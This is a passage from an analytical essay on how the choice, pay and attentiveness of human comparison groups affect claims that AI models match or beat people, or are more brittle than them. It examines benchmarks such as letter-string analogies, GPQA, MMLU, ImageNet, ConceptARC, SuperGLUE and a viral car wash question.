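Lewis and Mitchell replied that solvers need to know only which letter comes after which, not that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately designed letter-string puzzles without arithmetic, and the crowdworkers coped with the new alphabets. GPT-4 also seemed to understand the new order. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, it was almost always right, even for letters that had moved. For those moved letters, it also named the previous letter correctly about 97% of the time.

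A solver has to notice that n comes one place after t, and then find the letter one place after c. GPT-4 could do the second step when told what to look for, naming the next letter almost perfectly. But it could not give the distance between two letters, so it was apparently unreliable at the first step.

That first part can fairly be called counting when the step is two places. When the step is one, the solver only has to see that two letters are neighbours, which is arguably part of making an analogy. The counting argument is therefore more convincing for Hodel and West's puzzles, which use the wider step, than for the simple ones Lewis and Mitchell used.

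People can do the counting unaided, but GPT-4's success with code is still good evidence that it could do the rest of the task. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to rule out obstacles like the counting before they deny a competence. But the code also turns strange strings of letters into runs of numbers, which are common in training data. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found this restatement on its own.

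The code results therefore undermine the claim that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy at all. GPT-4 can still be called brittle when it works without code, because people handled the shuffled alphabet without a computer and it could not.

### Putting one study's people in another's place

| Study | People | Reward | Attention checks | Ordinary alphabet, simple puzzles | Shuffled alphabet, simple puzzles |
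|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 57 UCLA students | Course credit | None reported | GPT-3 beats people | Not tested |
| Hodel and West | 121 University of Washington students | Course credit | None reported | People slightly better than the UCLA students | People far ahead of GPT-3 |
| Lewis and Mitchell | 136 Prolific workers | $7 | Two checks, two people rejected | People beat GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | People beat all three by more |
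| Webb and colleagues, reply | 99 and 97 Prolific workers | $3 | One check, all passed | Not tested | People beat GPT-4, but not GPT-4 with code |

The finding that GPT-3 matches or beats people on ordinary letter strings depends on using the UCLA students as the baseline. Lewis and Mitchell's crowdworkers did better than GPT-3 on the simple puzzles, where its advantage over the students had been concentrated, even though GPT-3's own performance had not dropped. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the difference between the human samples may come from how they ran the experiment or from whom they recruited, but they do not try to separate the two.

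The difference between the crowdworkers' and the UCLA students' scores has several possible explanations. The crowdworkers had to pass attention checks to be paid and had perfect approval records to protect. The UCLA students received course credit, with no reported attention checks. They also saw the simple puzzles mixed with much harder ones, which might have led them to look for complications that were not there. But the Washington students did simple puzzles alone and scored only slightly higher than the UCLA students on the originals. This makes the mixture a less likely explanation for a large difference, though the comparison was not a controlled test.

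The crowdworkers did better than the UCLA students only on simple puzzles. On the harder ones with the ordinary alphabet, the two samples scored about the same. Lapses among the students could produce this pattern, since lapsing on a tenth of the puzzles would lower a score of 80% by eight points but a score of 30% by only three. Greater ability among the crowdworkers could also produce it, because the difference would show more on puzzles that people could mostly solve. We therefore can't tell from the pattern which explanation is correct.

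GPT-3 and plain GPT-4 look brittle on simple puzzles with shuffled alphabets, whichever available group of people serves as the baseline. Students in Washington and two separate groups of crowdworkers all did much better than the models. The UCLA students never tried these puzzles, but they scored only slightly below the Washington students on the originals, so it is hard to believe that they would have fallen below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle.

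The size of the human drop is less certain. The Washington students did as well with a step of two places as with a step of one, but the crowdworkers in the 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues did clearly worse with the wider step. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Each Washington student did all three versions and had seen an example with the shuffled alphabet, whereas the crowdworkers did six puzzles without that preparation. The Washington students' results for the two steps also came from puzzles with the ordinary alphabet.

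The claim that GPT-4 with code reaches human level depends more on which people are sampled. The preprint's count of errors implies that GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%), including 40 of the 60 with a step of one place (67%). Lewis and Mitchell's crowdworkers averaged 75% on puzzles with that step, and their scores varied little with the alphabet. GPT-4 would look somewhat weaker than those crowdworkers, but its score on 60 puzzles has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it might still match them.

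GPT-4's 58% is also an average of very different results. With code, it solved 64 of 80 puzzles of the four kinds that involved adding, replacing or deleting a letter, but only 6 of the 20 that involved sorting a string and none of the 20 that involved correcting a letter. Of its 20 answers to the letter-correction puzzles, 16 followed a valid alternative rule. Accepting such alternatives would raise GPT-4's score considerably, though it would raise the human score too.

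### Matrices and stories

The original study also used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with a missing entry. The solver works out the entry from the pattern in the rows and columns. GPT-3 beat a group of 40 UCLA students on these as well. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the matrix findings with an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B.

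Lewis and Mitchell paid 301 Prolific workers $6 each to solve the matrices, and rejected one for failing an attention check. These workers scored higher than the UCLA students, but this time GPT-4 still beat the stronger human sample, with 81.0% correct on the original matrices to their 71.5%. When the researchers moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. Each person saw only one version, so the small human rise may just reflect who was in each group. GPT-4's 33-point drop is far too large to explain that way, and it makes GPT-4 much more brittle than the people on this task.

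The results for stories are less clear. Solvers read a story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. In Lewis and Mitchell's test, 245 crowdworkers chose correctly 78% of the time, whether the correct story came first or second. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 of 18 when it came second. Rewording the correct story so that it looked less like the original lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 14 percentage points and people's by about 8. People were therefore somewhat sensitive to a change that should not matter, and Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to be sure that GPT-4 was more sensitive.

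### Newer models

All of these letter-string scores come from models that are now several generations old. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason before answering, which are now common. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence about how language models handle letter strings.

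Evidence from later models is less direct. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on one related task while GPT-4 and Llama-405B fell short. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports accuracies between 83.1% and 90.5% on questions it classes as analogical reasoning, with Qwen3-235B-A22B scoring highest and DeepSeek-R1 close behind. Those questions may be nothing like letter strings, and the figures show overall accuracy rather than a drop in accuracy. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence as conflicting on whether models can carry analogies over to new domains.

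GPT-4's results with code suggest that a current model with the same tool would do well on many of the shuffled puzzles, but this needs testing. If such a model solved nearly all the simple puzzles in both alphabets, it would outperform both the students and the crowdworkers, and the choice between those two baselines would no longer affect whether it is judged brittle.

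## Experts and laypeople

None of the people in the letter-string studies were specialists. On questions that need specialist knowledge, testing experts instead of laypeople can raise the human score by 30 points or more, so the same AI system may score above laypeople but below experts. On other questions, the choice may hardly matter.

### Three groups on one benchmark

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 language models with three groups of people on tasks meant to measure awareness, by which they mean the ability to represent and use information about something, such as one's own reasoning, other people or one's surroundings. In one task, respondents must say where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is. In another, they answer a very hard question, state how confident they are, and are scored only on how well their confidence matches their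 accuracy.

The researchers recruited twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers. They paid each person a flat $70 to answer 153 questions chosen to represent the full set of 14,381. They replaced five people whose answers failed quality checks. The models' scores below come from the same comparison.

| | Average age | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| IT engineers | 27.6 | 66.7 |
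| PhD students | 23.1 | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 17.0 | 62.7 |
| Best model | – | 66.8 |
| Median model | – | 57.9 |
| Weakest model | – | 42.3 |

The best model beats all three groups and the median model loses to all three, so neither result depends on which group is the baseline. The engineers scored only four points higher than the high-school students, and education may not explain the gap, since the engineers were also ten years older on average and each group was small. The researchers deliberately chose abilities that need little specialist knowledge, so none of the groups were really experts at these tasks.

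Part of the human score is also assumed. Three people who tried the test in advance got everything right on two tasks, recognising their own writing and recognising attempts at misuse. Li and colleagues then removed those tasks from the human test and gave every group 100% on them. Under the paper's scoring formula, these assumed scores supply 18.75 of each group's points. If people had averaged 90% on the two tasks, the engineers would be about two points behind the best model instead of 0.1.

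The assumption matters more for one of the paper's main findings, that most models lag behind people in self-awareness. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6% in that area, but half of the human score there is the assumed 100%. The newest models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Questions that need specialist knowledge

Expertise makes a much bigger difference on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes found in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web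 freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

A model that scored 50% would therefore be well above the skilled outsiders and well below the specialists.

Developers often use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. It keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Because of this selection, the two expert checkers would score 100% on Diamond and the non-experts less than 50%, so a meaningful human score would have to come from new people. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. These scores aren't comparable with the 34% and 65% above, which come from the full set.

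MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites a published estimate of 90% for experts, which it describes as the hypothesised score of a committee. No single person specialises in everything MMLU covers, so a model that scores below 90% may still outscore any individual. In the paper's own tests, laypeople averaged 57%.

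### One participant out of five

Bowman and colleagues studied whether people could get good answers from an AI system that knew more than they did. They hired five people through the company Surge AI and had each of them answer 100 MMLU questions without help. The 57% figure is the average for four of them and excludes the fifth, who got 84% right.

The researchers excluded the best performer because the experiment needed people who lacked knowledge that the model could supply. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought this person was unusually good at trivia. They also excluded the best performer in a reading test, in which five other people had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words. The excluded person scored 89%, and the other four averaged 49%.

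The exclusions were reasonable for that experiment, and the paper discusses the bias they could cause. They become a problem if someone else quotes 57% as the human score on MMLU. With the fifth person included, the mean is 62.4%, which changes some comparisons with the model:

| Model on MMLU | Score | Against four people (57%) | Against all five (62.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 57.2 | About equal | Model loses |
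| Shown five answered questions first | 61.9 | Model wins | About equal |
| Best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6 | Model wins | Model wins |

On the reading test, including the fifth person would raise the human mean from 49% to 57%. The model scored 59.2% when asked directly, so it would still be ahead.

Neither human mean on MMLU is very reliable. Even if the other four people had all scored 57%, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of all five would run from about 47% to 77%, and any differences between those four would widen it. Giving the same five people more questions would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from which five people the company happened to find.

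### The human error rate on ImageNet

A well-known claim that machines had overtaken people relied on an even smaller sample. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs for testing image recognition. In its main competition, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The program's top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the official label.

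*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) compared GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, with human annotators. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, often because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised, called A1 and A2. A1 practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. A2 practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet did worse than A1, with an error of 6.8% on A1's images, but better than A2, with an error of 5.8% on A2's images.

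On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, A1 made 11 mistakes (5.4%) and A2 made 24 (11.8%), so A1's lower error rate was not simply due to easier images. A1's extra practice probably helped, but only one person was tested at each level of practice, so talent or patience may also explain the difference. Nearly half of A2's errors came from overlooking the right category, which has more to do with knowing the list of categories than with recognising objects.

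People came to quote A1's 5.1% as the human error rate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a lower error rate and called it the first published result to surpass humans on this test. The paper also warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. GoogLeNet would already have surpassed humans if A2 had been the baseline.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) reversed the earlier result with better-trained people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, their five labellers were 3% to 9% more accurate than the models of early 2015. Only the best models of 2020 matched the best labeller on the original images.

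### Whether training affects the drop

These results show that expertise can change accuracy, but brittleness depends on how far accuracy drops when the images change. Shankar and colleagues measured both using ImageNetV2, a set of newer photographs of the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. Anyone who can recognise a coffee mug in the old photographs should also recognise one in the new photographs, so the switch should have little effect on accuracy.

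All five labellers co-wrote the paper. They practised on 3,000 of the original photographs, wrote a detailed guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. While labelling, they could look at the guide and at 100 example photographs for each category. Each person then labelled 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 new ones, shuffled together. Because many photographs fit several categories, any valid label counted as correct.

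The overall drops below are as published and in places differ slightly from the rounded scores. The last column is calculated from the published scores and covers the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things.

| | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop | Drop on objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
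| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

FixRes was more accurate than two trained people, labellers A and B, on the original photographs but less accurate than both on the new ones. It was clearly more brittle than they were, because its accuracy fell further.

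The size of the drop had little to do with the labellers' skill. Labeller A was more than five points less accurate than labeller E, but their accuracy fell by almost the same amount. With 1,000 photographs in each set, a difference of up to about two points for one person could be chance, so no labeller's accuracy clearly fell. Memory does not explain this steadiness, because labellers D and E had not seen the test photographs before, while A, B and C had seen them at least six months earlier.

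This does not settle whether the human drop depends on training, because all five labellers had a lot of it. Shankar and colleagues leave the question open, though they expect less-trained people to be less accurate and just as steady. They have good reason to, because someone who does not know that a category is on the list, as A2 often did not, should overlook it about equally often in old and new photographs. That would lower both scores and leave the drop almost unchanged. The labellers were also steady on objects, where knowing dog breeds does not help. Still, the new photographs might be harder in some way that only trained people can cope with, and finding out would require testing people without that training.

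Later work has sometimes left out this qualification. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites the experiment as confirming that "humans" do about equally well on the two sets, although so far this has been shown only for five researchers who had prepared for months.

The size of the models' drop is also open to question. When only the one official label counts as correct, as is usual, models lose 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of this drop to the new set having more photographs with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for that by accepting any valid label, and the models they tested still lost 5 to 8 points.

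Shankar's team may have missed some valid labels, however. They found more than one valid label in 18.2% of the original photographs, whereas Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found more than one in 33.3% and judged about 12% of the official labels wrong. If Shankar's team missed more valid labels in the new photographs than in the original ones, the models' true drop in accuracy would be smaller than measured. The labellers also had an advantage because they helped decide which labels were valid. They could not look up their own answers during the final review, but they probably still agreed with their earlier judgments more often than an outsider would. That would mainly raise their accuracy on both sets of photographs and should affect the drop between them much less.

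These drops describe models from 2020 and earlier. Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for conventional image classifiers, but by 5% to 6% for language models that can process images. The old labels therefore understate the accuracy of the newer models more, and a fair test of their brittleness would need corrected labels for both sets.

### Which people to use as a test of understanding

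A critic who says that a machine's failure shows it lacks understanding should compare the machine with people who understand the subject, even if they are not especially good at it. Studdiford and Lupyan's results on everyday problems suggest that people can understand a subject and still fail after a change that should not matter. A similar failure therefore does not show that a machine lacks understanding, even if experts would have succeeded.

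Expert success is too strict a test of whether an AI system understands a task. It shows that a mistake can be avoided, but not that everyone who makes it lacks understanding. Most people who miscalculate a restaurant bill understand addition, even though an accountant might have got it right.

The argument works only if the people understand the subject. The skilled outsiders who scored 34% on GPQA mostly lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required, so their errors do not excuse a machine's. Graduate chemistry questions need a baseline of people who know graduate chemistry, while nearly any adult can serve as the baseline for Studdiford and Lupyan's problems about soup and stoves.

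Researchers need a way to tell who understands the subject that doesn't depend on the altered problems. Otherwise, a critic could say that everyone who failed those problems lacked understanding, and a defender could say the opposite. Success on the original problems is some evidence of understanding, and being able to explain an answer or use the idea elsewhere is better evidence. Some cases will still be unclear, such as the adults who did little better than chance on indoor compass directions.

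A defender of machines can go only so far in choosing less able people to make a machine compare well, because the people must understand the subject and the size of their drop in performance also matters. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers were ordinary readers, but their performance dropped far too little to excuse the programs.

Experts are still useful for checking the test. If experts agree on the answers to the original and altered versions of a question, the alteration probably has not made it ambiguous or changed the right answer. *BrainBench* would have benefited from such a check. But a test's designers can consult experts about the answer key without requiring a machine to match the experts' scores.

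Some critics claim that a machine works unlike a human mind. For this claim, the pattern of errors matters more than the score, and the human errors used for comparison should come from a wide range of people. Shankar's five labellers, all computer scientists, got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The 72 models in the study all failed on 27 photographs, 19 of them of objects. This suggests a real difference between people and those models. But a dog-show judge would presumably have recognised more of the dogs, so five computer scientists cannot show how much human errors vary. A machine's errors would be better evidence that it works unlike a human mind if they differed from those of both experts and beginners.

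### Which people to use when a machine might do a job

An employer deciding whether a machine is fit for a job should compare it with the people who now do that job. Those workers can set a higher or lower standard than ordinary adults, and even two groups of professionals can give very different answers.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rate software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. They estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which later models have overtaken. The people they timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the particular task.

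On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who regularly look after that code. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

If the same ratio held for the main set of tasks, o3's 110 minutes would correspond to only 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. This calculation is only illustrative, because the fixes were few and came from one organisation, but it shows that saying a task takes a person two hours does not mean much without specifying what kind of person was timed.

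Contractors and maintainers are all professional programmers, but only the maintainers already know the code. A company should compare the AI agent with whoever would otherwise make the fix. If that is a maintainer, the baseline is someone who can finish it much faster. For a claim about programming ability, the contractor is the fairer comparison because the agent is also new to the code. Giving the agent the maintainers' notes and past discussions would make a comparison with maintainers fairer too.

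These times and success rates do not show who is more brittle. An employer worried about brittleness would also need to change the job in a way that should not matter and measure how much the current workers' results fall. For Rabanser and colleagues' reordered database columns, that means giving the reordered data to the staff as well as the software agent. The agent might be less reliable than the staff on the reordered data even if it did better on the usual version.

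A weak human sample can make an AI system look better than it is, even if the people in it come from the right profession. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, examined data from a comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians who had answered 195 questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words, against 211 for ChatGPT's, and one physician only asked a worried person why they thought they had pancreatic cancer.

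Those physicians were qualified, but writing a short reply to a stranger online is different from holding a consultation. The result is relevant to someone choosing between ChatGPT and the forum, but it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT could replace a doctor who can examine the patient and ask further questions.

Collins also points out that in debates about replacing professionals, people often picture an excellent doctor with a good bedside manner, when the available doctors vary a lot. Comparing machines with that imagined doctor could lead a hospital to reject one that would do better than its present staff. But if the staff make dangerous mistakes too often, doing better than them may not be enough, and the hospital also needs a limit on errors that applies to both people and machines.

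## Effort, pay and attention

Even well-chosen participants make a misleading baseline if they don't try. Many participants in these studies worked alone at a computer, on questions that meant little to them, for a few dollars or some course credit. Some probably stopped paying attention at times, which lowers human scores and affects how far those scores appear to drop when a task changes.

### How lapses change a drop

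Suppose people lapse on a share *l* of the questions. On the rest they try, and are right with probability *a*. When they lapse they are right only by luck, with probability *g*, which is 0.5 if there are two options. Their expected score is then:

observed accuracy = (1 − *l*)*a* + *lg*

Take people who get 95% right on the original task and 75% on the changed one when they try, with two options per question:

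| Lapses on original | Lapses on changed task | Original score | Changed score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.8825 | 0.7125 | 0.17 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.8825 | 0.65 | 0.2325 |

When the lapse rate is the same on both versions, the measured drop shrinks by that rate, here 15%, because lucky guesses add the same amount to both scores. This can reverse the verdict on a machine. One that fell from 0.90 to 0.72 would lose 0.18, less than attentive people lose but more than people with this lapse rate appear to lose.

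The drop grows when people lapse more on the changed task, perhaps because it is tedious or confusing. With subscript 0 for the original task and 1 for the changed one, the general formula is:

observed drop = (1 − *l*₀)(*a*₀ − *a*₁) + (*l*₁ − *l*₀)(*a*₁ − *g*)

In the last row of the table, the first part is 0.17 and the extra lapses add 0.0625. Inattention can therefore make people look either more or less robust than they are, and correcting for it requires knowing the lapse rate on each version.

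If people have to type or draw an answer, *g* is close to zero, so a constant lapse rate lowers both scores by the same proportion. The drop in percentage points still shrinks, but the ratio of the two scores, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure robustness, stays the same.

Researchers can estimate the lapse rate from attention checks. On a check with two options, people who lapse and guess will pass half the time. If attentive people always pass, a failure rate of 5% implies lapses on 10% of the checks. This estimate may be too low for the real questions, because someone can try on an easy check and give up on a hard problem.

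### The car wash question

In early 2026, a question spread online as a test of AI. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The intended answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, as in Tang's question about the rental car.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain why. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten attempts each, five models chose it every time and 33 never did. Opper, the company behind the test, sells access to AI models and tools for supplying them with context, and the write-up recommends such tools as a remedy.

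Wunderlich begins the write-up by claiming that "any human instinctively knows" the answer but, unlike Tang, went on to test people. The company Rapidata put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure. The result also casts doubt on Tang's assumption about the rental car.

By this measure, 46 of the 53 models did worse than people. Wunderlich also says that GPT-5, which chose "drive" seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human, but GPT-5's score comes from one system answering repeatedly, while the human figure comes from many people answering once. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score runs from about 35% to 93%. If asked repeatedly, people might each vary their answers as GPT-5 did, or most might always say "drive" and the rest always "walk".

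Rapidata says it shows short questions inside mobile apps, including games and the language-learning app Duolingo, to users who choose to answer them instead of watching an advert. It also says it vets users to keep out spam. A correct answer apparently earned them nothing extra, so people who wanted to get back to a game had good reason to answer quickly.

Carelessness could explain the wrong answers, but the share of respondents who must have been careless depends on how careless people answer. If they choose at random and everyone else chooses "drive", 57% of respondents must have been careless. If only 20% were careless and chose at random, the attentive respondents chose "drive" only 77% of the time, which leaves most of the wrong answers unexplained. But someone who skims the question and notices only "50 meters" and "walk or drive" will probably choose "walk". If all careless respondents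 did that, 28.5% would be enough. They would be using the shortcut that Wunderlich thinks misled the models, that short distances are for walking.

The question is also ambiguous, because it doesn't say where the car is. People usually assume a question is sincere, and hardly anyone would sincerely ask whether to drive a car to a car wash unless something was unusual, such as the car already being there. In that case, walking makes sense. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what a user means, and says you can get a person to give the unwanted answer too.

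The models' stated reasons mostly count against ambiguity as an excuse for their answers. Those reasons were about saving fuel and helping the environment, not about the car already being at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 is a possible exception, because its answer was to walk there and then drive the car through the wash. Ambiguity could also excuse the answers of the 10,000 people, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

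A correct answer can also have a bad reason behind it. Perplexity's Sonar model chose "drive" on its single attempt because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave much the same argument in all ten later attempts but concluded "walk" each time. Some of the people who chose "drive" may have had equally poor reasons.

Finally, some people may have read the question carefully, understood it as intended and still got it wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan's retest, in which people defended some of their wrong answers, makes this plausible. Given how Rapidata recruited people, hasty reading seems most likely to be the main cause, but the survey cannot show how much each explanation contributed. A second survey could remove most of the ambiguity by specifying that the dirty car is parked in the driveway, and could offer half the respondents a reward for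 the right answer. Any improvement from the reward would suggest carelessness, while the remaining errors would more likely come from people who understood the question and still got it wrong.

Neither result measures brittleness, because the question was asked in only one version. A second version could put the car wash five kilometres away. The distance should not matter to someone who realises that the car has to be there, so the fall in correct answers from five kilometres to 50 metres would show how much the short distance misleads people and models.

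### Removing people who do not try

Researchers can also try to keep careless people out of the sample. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) had particular reason to do so in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, because their participants could finish faster by pretending to fail. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to draw the result of applying the same transformation to a new grid. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle, and if they solved it, they had to explain the solution in words.

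Most participants did 17 puzzles, including three very simple ones that served as attention checks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of these checks, or whose explanations were empty or meaningless, such as "Nice". This removed 67 of the 482 participants, 55 of them for their explanations.

Nearly all of the excluded participants came from Mechanical Turk. Judging by the published counts, the researchers excluded 63 of 267 participants on Mechanical Turk (24%) but only 4 of 215 on Prolific (2%). The platforms may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers changed several things during the study. They paid the first group on Mechanical Turk $5 for 11 puzzles. After seeing that some participants ignored the instructions, they raised the payment to $10 and the usual number of puzzles to 17, which increased the pay per puzzle by about 29%. They also began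 to require a "Master" qualification and a record of at least 2,000 tasks with 99% approved, whereas the first group had needed only 95% approval. They later moved to Prolific, partly for technical reasons and partly to vary the source of their data. The researchers did not report how many of the excluded participants belonged to the first group.

Participants tended to follow the instructions on every puzzle or on none, so excluding those who ignored them removes almost all the lapses. Exclusion would help much less if everyone lapsed occasionally.

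The exclusions raised the human score, but not by enough to explain people's lead over the machines tested. The remaining participants got 91% right, averaged over the test's 16 concepts. If all 67 excluded people had been kept and had scored zero on the same number of puzzles as the others, the average would still have been about 78%. The best program, which had won a competition on similar puzzles, averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%, though much newer models now exist.

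The rules may also have removed some capable people. Participants explained only the puzzles they had solved, so someone excluded for writing "Nice" had solved at least one, though possibly a very easy one. Others may have failed the simplest puzzles because they did not understand them.

The rules did not remove every careless answer either. Moskvichev and colleagues examined a sample of the remaining mistakes and found that many were obvious slips, such as a grid one square too large. In other cases people had apparently given up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the one they were given. The slips came from people who were trying, but a blank grid could come from someone who never tried or from someone who tried hard and got stuck.

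### Bonuses for right answers

Attention checks mainly catch people who are not reading. They are less likely to catch someone who reads a maths problem but guesses because solving it would take five minutes. Paying for correct answers might persuade that person to work it out.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared flat pay with bonus pay in two pilots for a larger study, in which people answered MMLU questions first alone and then with help from a chatbot. In one pilot, they paid 100 Prolific workers a flat $5. In the other, they paid 60 different workers the same $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $1.30.

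The researchers compared the pilots on three sets of maths questions. They split the results by which of three chatbots a person had and by whether the person answered alone, tried the question before using the chatbot, or went straight to the chatbot. The group with the bonus had the higher average in 19 of the 27 comparisons, and its accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher overall.

This is only weak evidence that the bonus made people try harder. If the bonus made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favourable to the bonus would occur about 2.6% of the time. But the comparisons were not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them. The two groups may also have differed in ability. In 18 of the 27 comparisons, people were using a chatbot, so those scores do not measure how well people do unaided.

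The bonus was small as well. Someone who solved a hard problem in five minutes would have earned an extra 10 cents, so the pilots cannot show how people would perform with a lot at stake. They suggest that adding a few cents to a typical online study will not change its human baseline much. A 3-point gain would matter little beside the gap of about 72 points between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC, but it could change which scores higher when people and a machine are nearly level.

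A bonus changes how brittle people look only if it helps more on one version of a task than on the other. If people already try their best on the original questions, which are easy, but guess on the altered ones, a bonus would raise only their score on the altered questions and make them look more robust. Chang and colleagues did not pair original questions with altered versions, so their pilots do not test for this effect.

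### Low pay and faulty answer keys

Bad pay is an appealing explanation when people score surprisingly low on simple tests. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, suggest it for some of the human scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of language understanding. The best AI systems at the time beat the human score on six of the ten. Different researchers had measured the human scores, with very different pay and training:

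| Test | Hourly pay | Preparation and screening | Human score | Best of the top five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests measured by SuperGLUE's creators | $23.75 | Practice on 30 examples, with a minimum score to continue | 76.6 to 100 | From 3.7 points below people to 3.4 above |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | $17, or $7.60 in training | Practice on 20 examples, at least 65% right to continue | 93.6 | 96.0 |
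| Reading with common-sense knowledge (ReCoRD) | $3.60 | Written guidelines and a good approval record | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| Questions about several sentences (MultiRC) | Not stated | Native speakers | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | Not stated | No dictionary meanings given | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain the machines' lead on ReCoRD, and that unknown pay might explain the many human errors on MultiRC. Machines had their biggest leads on these two tests, which fits the suggestion, but the researchers did not test it, and the tests differ in much more than pay. On the six best-paid tests, workers could continue only if they did at least as well as the median worker in training, so their high scores may be due as much to selection as to pay.

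The scoring method also counts against carelessness as the main explanation for the low MultiRC score. Four people answered every question and the researchers took the majority answer, so the others would usually outvote one inattentive person. Carelessness could explain the score only if several people lapsed on the same questions.

A wrong answer key better explains some of these errors. One MultiRC question asks which factors change an object's motion. The key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass". Another asks how old an art collector was when he died, which the text gives as 81. The key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81". No amount of pay or effort would help a person predict these labels. A machine trained on questions from the same source could learn the labellers' habits, including some of their mistakes.

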